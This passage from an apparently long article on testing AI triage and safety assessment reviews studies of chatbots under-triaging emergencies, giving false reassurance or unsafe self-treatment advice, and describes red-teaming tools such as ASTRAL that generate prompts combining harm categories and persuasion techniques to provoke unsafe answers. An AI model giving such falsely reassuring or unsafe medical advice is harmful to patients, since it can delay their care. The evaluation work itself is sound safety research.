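The result also depends on how common emergencies are. Half of these cases were emergencies, far more than a general advice service would see. If only 1 in 100 were emergencies, and each system kept the same error rates for emergencies and non-emergencies, then over 10,000 messages Kimi would miss about one emergency, under-triage 1,056 other patients and over-triage 1,056. AQ would under-triage 528 and over-triage 1,716. With the same weights, Kimi's total harm would be only 1.5 times AQ's. If a delayed appointment counted as no worse than an unnecessary one, the two totals would be almost equal.

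How much weight to give each kind of failure is a value judgment that no test can settle. Evaluators can at least report a separate count for each kind, so that a hospital can apply its own weights and adjust for its own mix of patients.

### When the urgency is right and the answer is unsafe

Cai and colleagues also rated the worst medical error in each reply, from 0 for none to 3 for one that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. DeepSeek's replies recommended the emergency department in every emergency, yet 8 of its 150 replies contained an error rated 3, more than any other system. In one case, a man's trapped foreskin was cutting off blood flow. The replies from DeepSeek and Kimi correctly recommended the emergency department, so neither would count as a triage error, but they also included detailed instructions for trying to fix the problem himself. The raters judged this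 unsafe because repeated failed attempts could delay his treatment.

False reassurance can also undo a correct warning. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, therefore counted a reply as dangerous under-triage if it contained reassurance likely to delay care, even when it used urgent wording elsewhere. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 24 urgent cases, each with three prompts, one for a patient, one for a general physician and one for a specialist. Of the 72 replies, 19 failed, including ten to patients and three to specialists, although the medical facts were identical. The numbers are small and each prompt ran once, but the difference matters because patients are the least able to notice that reassurance is wrong.

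A system's stated confidence may not help them either. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence all 23 times they under-triaged an emergency. But they also reported it in 95.6% of all their ratings, so their stated confidence carried almost no information.

Other dangerous faults are omissions. Clinicians end a consultation with *safety-netting*, which means telling the patient what changes to watch for and what to do if they happen. If the assistant tells the woman with back pain to see a doctor within a few days but doesn't mention fever or vomiting, every sentence may be true, but she won't know when to seek care sooner. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave complete safety-netting in 44 of the 60 replies assessed for it, and the other two models did so less often.

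The respiratory study combines these requirements in one outcome. Two respiratory physicians marked each reply without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled the important disagreements. A reply was "clinically acceptable" only if it met all of these conditions:

- It scored at least 3 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness.
- It scored at least 2 out of 3 for safety.
- It contained no major factual or safety error.
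- It identified every warning sign the panel had marked as essential.
- Its advice was no less urgent than the acceptable range.

In the first of two rounds, ChatGPT-5.5 met this standard on 88.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 81.3% and Grok 4.1 on 74.0%. On the 50 questions about cases that needed emergency care, they met it 78%, 68% and 58% of the time. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended an acceptable level of urgency on 42 of those 50 questions but gave an acceptable answer to only 39, so at least three of its answers failed for a reason other than urgency.

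The study's other triage figures for these 50 emergency questions are slightly inconsistent. No reply can be too urgent for an emergency, so each should be acceptable, under-triaged or without a recommendation. For ChatGPT-5.5, the study reports 42 acceptable replies and 4 under-triaged ones, which leaves 4. But the model omitted a recommendation on only 2 of all 150 questions, so at least 2 replies are unaccounted for, and the reported under-triage rate of 8% may be too low.

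However, the composite's urgency condition has no upper limit. A model that told everyone with a cough to go to hospital could always meet it, so over-triage still needs a separate count.

### More plausible and less complete

A change to the question can improve an answer by one measure and worsen it by a more important one. Suppose the man with chest pain asks what might be wrong, and the assistant suggests indigestion, a strained muscle or inflamed rib cartilage. All three are plausible, but the list leaves out a heart attack.

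*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Three language models proposed possible diagnoses for each question, and those proposed by at least two models formed a reference list. *Plausibility* was the share of an answer's diagnoses that appeared on the list. *Safety-critical coverage* was the share of the dangerous diagnoses on the list that the answer mentioned. The man's answer would score 100% on plausibility and, if a heart attack were the only dangerous diagnosis on the list, 0% on safety-critical coverage.

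The researchers then had a model rewrite each question as a neutral, third-person case description, without the patient's emotions or irrelevant details. GPT-5-mini's plausibility rose from 78.1% to 87.9%, while its safety-critical coverage fell from 44.3% to 25.3%. Its average list shrank from 7.5 diagnoses to 3.4. The other four models changed in the same directions, but their safety-critical coverage fell by only 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points.

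Part of the cause may be the final request rather than the neutral tone. Every rewritten question ended by asking for "the most likely diagnosis", and a model that answers that literally has no reason to list dangerous but less likely ones. Li and colleagues tried changing only some features of the questions. Removing irrelevant details and patients' own guesses had little effect, while changing the structure or tone had more.

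Low coverage isn't necessarily a failure, either. The physicians who originally answered these patients mentioned only 16.7% of the safety-critical diagnoses, a smaller share than any model did. A doctor can rule out a danger without naming it, or send the patient for tests that would find it. To decide whether an omission matters, an evaluator also has to look at what the reply tells the patient to do.

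### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely discussed test of this kind is of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it over the next few days and published the results in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They then varied the patient's race, the patient's sex, a barrier to care such as lack of insurance, and a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. Applying all 16 combinations of these four factors to the 60 vignettes gave 960 answers.

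Three physician authors independently chose the correct level of urgency for each vignette. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.90), although they all worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the table covers only these. For the other half, either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct.

| Level needed | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
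|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The widely reported 51.6% represents 33 missed emergencies in 64 answers about two illnesses. One patient had an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. The answers came largely from asking the same two questions many times, so they provide little evidence of how often the product misses emergencies in general. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the product missed none in 128 answers.

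In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health flagged the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. All five errors on ketoacidosis came in the version with blood results, where the product identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

In cases with two acceptable levels, reassuring or alarming remarks from others raised the share of answers in which the advice shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the shifted advice was still acceptable. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important one.

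Ramaswamy and colleagues think the most serious finding may be another omission. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood results. An urgency score would not detect this, because ChatGPT Health recommended the same level of care every time.

### Did the answer format cause the failures?

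The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer without asking questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually go this way. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be harder, because patients leave out symptoms that the vignettes stated clearly.

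Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six other leading models. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, and a physician checked that the urgency hadn't changed. Two language models placed the free-text replies on the scale.

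| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The judges had coded every one of those free-text "misses" as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. A physician who reviewed one such reply agreed with that coding and also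 considered the advice appropriate and safe.

The models wrote a new reply for each format, so the advice itself may have differed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, but they sometimes describe the result as identical advice receiving different scores, which their experiment can't establish.

The opposite effect can also occur. In an earlier experiment that used the authors' own asthma case, three of five models chose the answer letter for emergency care in 0 to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care in every free-text reply. The first version of the paper concluded from this experiment that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but that general claim has since been withdrawn.

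They also suggest comparing the six models' 17% with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which missed one of the four emergencies when the patient was a white man with no added remarks or barriers. The 25% is probably too low, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variations of the asthma vignette without test results, and the variation used for the comparison happened to be the exception.

The six models failed on the same vignette in every format, sending the patient to the emergency department in at most 4 of 12 answers. Either current models share a weakness in handling asthma or the standard is too strict. The reviewing physician did not think this patient clearly needed the emergency department, so for asthma the result depends on which clinicians set the standard.

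### Better than physicians and still unsafe

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Microsoft AI reported that month in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

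Both sets of findings can be true, because diagnosing a condition is a different task from deciding how soon a patient needs care. ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis and still told some patients to wait a day or two. Those answers would have counted as correct in a test of diagnosis. MAI-DxO could also gather missing information, whereas ChatGPT Health had to answer from one message.

The comparisons also differ. Microsoft measured its system against physicians, while Ramaswamy and colleagues measured ChatGPT Health against a standard that physicians had set with guidelines at hand. They did not give the vignettes to doctors working under the same restrictions, who might have missed some of the emergencies too. A system can beat physicians on average and still make dangerous errors. MAI-DxO was wrong on one in five of the typical emergency cases, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much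 harm those errors would have done.

A fairer comparison would give the system and physicians the same patients, let both ask questions, and grade the final advice on urgency as well as diagnosis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that anyone who asks about the glucose reading gets the same number.

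## Coverage of inputs, written requirements and model internals

Coverage is meant to measure how much the tests have left out, which an evaluator cannot learn even from grading the answers well. A coverage figure is a fraction, so it means little until the tester states the denominator, which is the full set of things the tests were supposed to reach.

Suppose a tester describes patients' messages to the triage assistant using eight features, such as the complaint, the patient's age and the tone, and gives each feature five possible values. Forty well-chosen messages can include every possible pair of values, so the tester could correctly report 100% coverage. But the same messages include at most 32% of the possible combinations of three values, and 0.01% of the combinations of all eight.

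The denominator of a coverage measure can be a list of input features, the rules that the assistant should follow, or the parts of the neural network that a message can activate.

### Covering every combination of features

When there are only a few features, a tester can cover every combination of them. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether language models give harmful answers. It combines 14 categories of harm (such as self-harm and financial crime), six writing styles (such as slang and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, giving 1,260 tests. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes using ASTRAL on o3-mini before its release.

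This design reaches 100% coverage before the first test runs, because the tool requests prompts for every combination. However, the prompts may not test what their labels describe. One published example in the animal abuse category is a question about how communities could better prevent cruelty to animals. A model can answer that helpfully without doing any harm, but the prompt still counts towards its combination. Three prompts are also few for a combination that only sometimes leads to unsafe answers.

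For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues drew 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing collection, with 90 from each category. They tested seven models, all now old. On five of them, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as the BeaverTails prompts. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version produced 22% and 31% more.

These results are only weak evidence that covering every combination helps. Both sets of prompts were balanced across the 14 categories, and the model that wrote ASTRAL's prompts had access to 20 examples per category that had already led GPT-3.5 to give unsafe answers. Those examples may explain much of the gain.

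*STELLAR* later compared ASTRAL with random testing and with a method that covers combinations of four features. ASTRAL found more failures than the other two on only two of six models, and its failures fell into fewer groups of similar failures. Counting failures is a slightly unfair test of coverage, though, because covering combinations is meant to avoid leaving any out, and a method can do that well without finding the most failures.

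A category can also be too broad to reveal a gap. Ugarte and colleagues call fentanyl the leading cause of drug-related deaths, but only one of the 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails mentions it. A tester who counted categories would have thought drugs were well covered. ASTRAL's own list has the same weakness, since it puts drugs and weapons in one category. To address this, Ugarte and colleagues let the model that writes the tests search recent news. On Llama 2, which was 16 months old at the time, the search raised the number of unsafe answers from 21 to 54.

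### Covering pairs of values

Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, as it did with STELLAR's thirteen features. Even eight features with five values each have 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. *Combinatorial testing* instead covers combinations of fewer features, most often pairs.

Eight features can be paired in 28 ways, and each pair of features has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 700 pairs of values to cover. A message has one value for each feature, so it covers 28 of these pairs. If no pair appeared twice, 25 messages would be enough. With eight features some repetition is unavoidable, so real sets are somewhat larger.

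| What the tests must include | Number that exist | Covered by each test | Fewest tests in principle | Time at five seconds a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 700 | 28 | 25 | 2 minutes |
| Every three values | 7,000 | 56 | 125 | 10 minutes |
| Every four values | 43,750 | 70 | 625 | 52 minutes |
| All eight values | 390,625 | 1 | 390,625 | 23 days |

The case for testing small combinations is based on studies of ordinary software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most failures, that progressively fewer failures need three or more, and that nearly all need no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) call this finding the key insight behind combinatorial testing. NIST gives the example of a two-parameter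 fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. According to NIST, several studies found that tests covering all combinations of four to six values detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

The invented assistant's fault also depends on two conditions occurring together, a blood thinner and a head injury. If both are on the tester's list, random sampling may still miss the combination, but a set of messages that covers every pair will include it. With 20 complaints and 10 medicines, such a set needs at least 200 messages.

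Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions. Suppose the assistant handles a head injury on blood thinners correctly when the patient describes it plainly, and fails only when the patient plays it down as "just a little bump". With two values for each of three features, four messages cover every pair:

| Message | Complaint | Medicine | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest pain | None | Plain |
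| 2 | Chest pain | Blood thinner | Plays it down |
| 3 | Blow to the head | None | Plays it down |
| 4 | Blow to the head | Blood thinner | Plain |

Pairwise coverage is 100%, but these are only four of the eight complete combinations, and the dangerous one is missing. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a NIST review of 15 years of medical device recalls, which found one error that involved four parameters. The article also cites estimates that pairwise testing could identify 50 to 97% of software faults, a range too wide to reassure anyone testing a medical product.

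NIST's findings may not carry over to language models. A fault in an ordinary program typically appears whenever certain conditions hold, while a model's answer can depend on the wording of the whole message. The STELLAR paper reports that covering combinations of four features revealed about as many unsafe answers as random testing did.

Testing a combination once is also less informative with a language model, because its answer to the same message can change between runs. Testing every pair ten times is therefore a more useful target than testing every pair once.

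### Choosing the denominator

A tester can change a coverage figure without changing the tests. Suppose the tests reach 18 of the 20 complaints on a list, or 90%. The tester then divides each complaint among three age groups, which makes 60 combinations. The same tests reach 39 of these, so coverage falls to 65%. Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same list, and testers should finalize that list before a campaign starts.

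The list of combinations should leave out impossible ones, such as a pregnant 85-year-old. Otherwise full coverage is unattainable, and a low figure could reflect either real gaps in testing or impossible combinations. The tester also has to define when a combination counts as covered. ASTRAL counts it when it requests a prompt with those features, but a stricter tester would check that the finished prompt has them.

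It is harder to know whether the list is complete. If the tester leaves blood thinners off the list, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including them. Testers can draw up the list from real patients' messages, clinical guidelines and records of past incidents, and each source helps fill gaps in the others. Patients' messages show how people describe their symptoms but include few rare emergencies, while guidelines include those emergencies but not the ways patients play them down.

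Ordinary coverage figures also weight every item equally. If the tests cover 19 of 20 patient complaints, the untested one could be hay fever or chest pain, so a list of the untested complaints is more useful to a hospital than the percentage.

### Deriving tests from written rules

Most applications built on language models have written instructions, and a tester can measure coverage as a share of the rules in them. The triage assistant's instructions might require it to state one of four levels of urgency and to tell patients which symptoms to watch for. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extracts such rules from a prompt and generates tests for each one.

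Their main example is a prompt for labelling words. The input is a sentence and one of its words, and the model must return only a short tag for the word's part of speech, such as "NN" for a noun. PromptPex works as follows:

1. GPT-5 describes what a valid input looks like, in this case a sentence and a single word from it.
2. It extracts rules about the output, such as "return only the tag".
3. It writes the opposite of each rule, such as "return the tag and the name of the part of speech".
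4. For every rule and every opposite, it writes valid inputs that might lead a model to behave that way. One opposite rule produced a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might tempt a model to return two tags.
5. The model under test answers, and a judge checks whether the answer complies with the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on 22 prompts and four models. On every model, PromptPex's tests caused more violations than tests that GPT-5 wrote without the extracted rules. Tests based on opposite rules caused more violations than tests based on the rules themselves, and the difference was largest on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four models.

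PromptPex links each test to a rule, so a developer can see which rules have tests and correct the list of rules if the tool has misread the prompt. Sharma and colleagues note that prompts have no equivalent of code coverage, but argue that a test set covering every rule is exhaustive if the rules capture the whole prompt. That is optimistic, since one test per rule is no more exhaustive than one test per pair of values.

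The rules may also be incomplete or wrong. On average, a judge found 89% of the extracted rules in the original prompts. The others filled gaps in the prompts, such as whether a news article could belong to two categories. To check for missing rules, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each prompt from its extracted rules and a description of the task, then compared how often models violated the original and rebuilt versions. They reported 96.8% agreement, measured by cosine similarity. This measure ignores scale, so a rebuilt prompt that doubled every violation rate would still score 100%.

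A more basic limitation of PromptPex for clinical advice is that its rules are meant to describe only the output, and its judge receives the prompt and the answer but not the patient's message. The judge can check that a reply states a level of urgency, but not that the level suits the patient. It can't check a rule such as "send patients with crushing chest pain to the emergency department" without seeing that message. Sharma and colleagues say that the tool checks compliance, not correctness. PromptPex also handles only single requests, so it can't test a rule about what the assistant should do later in a conversation.

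### Matching existing tests to requirements

PromptPex can link a test to a rule because it generates the test from that rule. If the tests come from elsewhere, someone has to work out which requirements they address. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this automatically for programs written by a language model. The "prompt" here is the description of what the program should do that was given to the model.

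One of their examples is a function that takes two positive whole numbers, n and m. The description has three requirements:

1. Compute the average of the whole numbers from n through m.
2. Round it to the nearest whole number and convert that to binary.
3. If n is greater than m, return −1.

Three tests check that the function returns 11 (binary for three) for inputs 1 and 5, 1010 (binary for ten) for 7 and 13, and −1 for 7 and 5.

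Code coverage cannot reveal missing code. Suppose the model writes a program that omits the third requirement. Either of the first two tests runs every line of it, so code coverage is already 100% and a tester guided by it would consider the third test redundant. But only the third test exposes the fault, because the program returns zero instead of −1.

Tambon and colleagues instead measure whether a test fits a requirement, using a language model's *surprise*. The less probable a model considers a piece of text, the more it is surprised by it. If the probability is p, the surprise is −log p. The method has four steps:

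1. A program splits the description into separate requirements.
2. A language model receives the description and a test, along with the question of whether the test follows from the description. The method records the model's surprise at the answer "yes".
3. The method repeats the question while directing the model's *attention* to one requirement. Attention weights determine how strongly each part of a text influences the model's processing of the other parts.
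4. If the surprise falls by enough, the test covers that requirement.

To direct attention to the chosen requirement, the method increases the weights on it whenever they make up less than 10% of the total. If they make up 2%, for instance, the method multiplies them by five and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which brings the requirement's share to about 9%.

The condition for coverage is:

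H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ

Here *H* is the surprise, *T* is the test and *R* is the full set of requirements. *Rᵢ⁺* is the requirement receiving extra attention, and *τ* is a threshold of zero or less, which Tambon and colleagues tuned on a few examples. The coverage of a set of tests is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers.

As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 70% on the test with 7 and 5, for a surprise of 0.36 (using natural logarithms). Extra attention to the third requirement raises the probability to 80%, so the surprise falls to 0.22. With a threshold of −0.05, that drop is large enough for the test to cover the requirement. Extra attention to the first requirement lowers the probability to 65%, so the surprise rises to 0.43 and the test doesn't cover that requirement.

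When Tambon and colleagues ran the real calculation with the model Qwen2.5-Coder, the first two tests covered the first two requirements, and only the third test covered the third. Without that test, coverage would have been two-thirds, and the tester could have seen from the uncovered requirement what to test next.

### Finding faults with requirement coverage

To find out whether this guidance helps, Tambon and colleagues collected faulty programs that an initial set of tests had missed. They used 88 programs for problems in HumanEval+ and 68 for problems in LiveCodeBench, two collections of Python tasks. They then had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests under two conditions, giving it either the description with the uncovered requirements marked or the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked.

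A fault counted as *triggered* if a test made the faulty program and a correct one behave differently. It counted as *detected* only if the test also passed on the correct program and failed on the faulty one.

| Collection | Guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Uncovered requirements | 81 of 88 (92%) | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| HumanEval+ | Unexecuted lines | 54 of 88 (61%) | 16 of 88 (18%) |
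| LiveCodeBench | Uncovered requirements | 52 of 68 (76%) | 39 of 68 (57%) |
| LiveCodeBench | Unexecuted lines | 35 of 68 (51%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |

Requirement coverage did much better on both collections, though line coverage helped find nine faults in total that requirement coverage missed. The last two columns differ because of the test oracle problem again, as many tests used an input that would have exposed the fault but gave the wrong expected output.

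The wrong expected outputs also complicate the comparison. The model guided by unexecuted lines was working from a faulty program and could easily mistake the program's wrong behaviour for the right answer, whereas the model guided by requirements had the correct description. No third condition supplied the description without any markings, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of measuring coverage from the benefit of reading the description.

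A separate analysis is better evidence for the measure itself. After controlling for the number of tests, sets with higher requirement coverage detected more faults. For sets of three tests on HumanEval+, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detection by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder measured the coverage, but only by 15 points when Gemma 3 did. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 7 and 9 points respectively. The effect was smaller for larger sets.

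Tambon and colleagues evaluated their method only on generated code, not on free-text answers. A test of code includes an exact expected output, which the model can compare with the requirements. A patient's message comes with no expected output, so a tester would have to add one, such as the acceptable levels of urgency, and check that the measure still worked. The method also needs access to a model's attention weights, but that model doesn't have to be the system under test, so a tester could still apply the method to an assistant built on a closed model.

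Even a perfect measure of requirement coverage would include only the requirements somebody had written down. If the triage assistant's instructions never mention blood thinners, its tests can cover every requirement and still miss that fault. The judge for the coffee brand's ordering assistant had the same limitation.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage doesn't depend on anyone writing a list of features or rules. A neural network consists of many small units called *neurons*, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for a given input. DeepXplore introduced the measure in 2017 for networks that mostly classify images. In its simplest form:

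neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

Almost any message runs all of a network's code, but different messages activate different neurons strongly.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron coverage and six related measures on language models, including BERT from 2018, T5 from 2019 and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. All are old and far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

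The choice of threshold can determine the result. On the same 5,000 inputs, coverage varied as follows:

| Threshold | BERT | T5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |

At the lowest threshold, these inputs activate every neuron in BERT, so more tests cannot raise coverage. A tester who used coverage to decide when to stop would first have to justify the threshold.

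Ren and colleagues then asked whether inputs that cause errors add more coverage than other new inputs. They took texts that a model had classified correctly and altered each one in two ways, making a noisy version that left the model's answer the same and an erroneous version that made it wrong. In one task, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

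The noisy versions serve as a control, because without them any rise in coverage from the erroneous inputs could look like a response to the errors. In the detailed results, noisy inputs raised coverage by an average of 4.6 percentage points and erroneous ones by 4.8. Ren and colleagues report the additional coverage from errors as 0.32%, although their text also gives 0.28%. By any of these figures, nearly all the added coverage came from the inputs being new, so a rise in neuron coverage is very little evidence that the tests are finding errors.

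The measures were better at detecting how varied a set of tests was. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them. The measures ranked the three sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations, each combining a measure, its setting and a model. In another, the most varied set contained texts from two categories. The other two sets, one the same size and one half as large, each contained texts from a single category. The measures ranked these three sets correctly in 30 of 33 configurations.

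Random ordering would produce the right ranking about one time in six, so both results are far better than chance. But the second is less impressive than it looks, because larger sets usually activate more neurons, and that alone would put the smallest set last. A tester who knows the categories can also count them without examining neurons.

### Searching for inactive neurons

A fuzzer can also use neuron coverage instead of code coverage, keeping an altered text if it raises neuron coverage. Ren and colleagues used each of several methods to generate 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals, and counted how many changed a correct classification into a wrong one.

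| How the fuzzer chose texts to keep | Errors in 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| Random mutation, without coverage | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations above or below the range seen in training | 1,815 |
| Activations above that range only | 1,801 |
| Any of the three measures | 2,045 |

Simple neuron coverage made almost no difference. Combining the three measures raised the share of errors from 15.89% with random mutation to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the detailed results support 4.56 percentage points.

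Even this gain may overstate the benefit, because the comparison gave each method the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. Ren and colleagues report that the combined method took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and more than two hours on text generation, but they give no times for random mutation. If random mutation is much faster, it could try more texts in the same time and might find as many errors. Experiments with planted faults could test whether coverage leads testers to different faults or only to more examples of the same ones.

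Neuron coverage also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that offer closed models generally don't provide. A hospital whose assistant runs on such a model can't measure neuron coverage, but it can still check which kinds of message and which written rules its tests have covered.

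## Counting distinct kinds of failure

Testers can also measure coverage by counting how many different kinds of failure a campaign has found. The number of failing tests is a poor measure of this, because one fault can cause many of them. The longer chest-pain campaign against the invented triage assistant produced 300 failures from a single fault, and one added instruction might fix them all. *CAFD* (2026), a study of fault-finding in neural networks, gives the same reason for estimating the number of faults as well as counting failures.

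People who test ordinary software have the same problem. Fuzzers try to discard repeated crashes automatically, for instance by comparing the lists of functions that were running when the program crashed. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked such rules against actual repairs and traced 57,142 crashing inputs to just nine bug fixes. The rules mistook repeated crashes from one bug for separate bugs, and they also grouped different bugs together. About 16% of the function-list labels matched more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per label could have thrown away the only evidence of a second bug. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both mistakes in tests of the software built into devices.

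### Grouping failures by similarity

Bad advice leaves no list of functions to compare, so testers usually group failures like this:

1. Confirm the failures. *MedQ-Engine* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in models that assess medical images, runs every test several times and keeps those that fail more often than a set threshold.
2. Turn each failure into numbers, usually an embedding of the message, the reply or a summary of what went wrong.
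3. Cluster the embeddings. *Hierarchical clustering*, for example, starts with every failure in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.
4. Choose the number of clusters, often with the *silhouette score*.
5. Show examples from each cluster to an expert, who merges clusters that contain the same problem and splits clusters that mix different ones.

The silhouette score compares how close a failure is to its own cluster and to the next one:

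silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here *a* is the failure's average distance from the others in its cluster, and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The tester averages the scores of all failures for each possible number of clusters and picks the number with the highest average.

The second step determines what counts as similar. A pregnant woman who asks about heartburn tablets and a man who calls his chest pressure heartburn send similar messages, but the assistant fails them for different reasons. Embeddings of the messages alone might group these two together and separate the woman from a pregnant patient with a headache. To avoid this, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe each error and embeds the description together with the question. *STELLAR* grouped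 failures by the drivers' requests to compare testers, but by the assistant's answers to identify types of failure for an engineer to review.

The choice of clustering method can matter just as much. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) reports tests on image-processing networks with known faulty scenarios. Two procedures that differed only in the clustering algorithm recovered 4% and 77% of those scenarios on average. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses the number of clusters to estimate the number of faults, but describes this estimate as an approximation.

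In ordinary software, developers can tell which crashes shared a bug by seeing which ones stop after a single fix. The developer of an assistant can try something similar by adding an instruction, for example about pregnancy, and rerunning every failing test several times. The tests that now pass probably failed because of the same fault, though a new instruction can also change unrelated answers.

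Experts can also group failures without clustering. For *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, reviewers read the system's faulty analyses of 148 patients and coded 178 separate failures, because some analyses contained more than one. Clustering normally puts each failing test in a single group, so it would miss the additional failures. Unlike a simple count of clusters, the review also distinguished the reason for a failure from the form it took, and included a clinician's rating of how much harm each failure could do.

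### Coverage and entropy

To compare several testers, researchers pool all their failures, cluster the pool once, and see which clusters each tester reached:

cluster coverage = clusters containing at least one of the tester's failures ÷ all clusters

This measure treats one failure in a cluster the same as a hundred. *Normalised entropy* measures how evenly a tester's failures are spread:

normalised entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all clusters) ÷ ln K

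Here *p* is the share of the tester's failures in a cluster, *K* is the number of clusters, and an empty cluster adds nothing. The result is 1 if the failures are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one cluster. Suppose three testers each find 100 failures, and the pool has four clusters.

| Tester | Failures in each cluster | Cluster coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0.42 |
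| B | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1.00 |
| C | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

For tester A, the sum is 0.85 × 0.163 + 3 × 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.588, and dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives 0.42. Tester C has higher entropy than A despite missing two kinds of failure, so entropy can't replace coverage.

Coverage also tends to rise with the number of failures, since a larger set is more likely to include something rare. Researchers can remove the advantage of a larger set by comparing samples of equal size. Ten failures drawn at random from tester A's 100 would cover 56% of the clusters on average, while ten of B's would cover 95%. Equal samples therefore give lower coverage to a tester whose failures are mostly of one kind.

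### Rewarding failures unlike earlier ones

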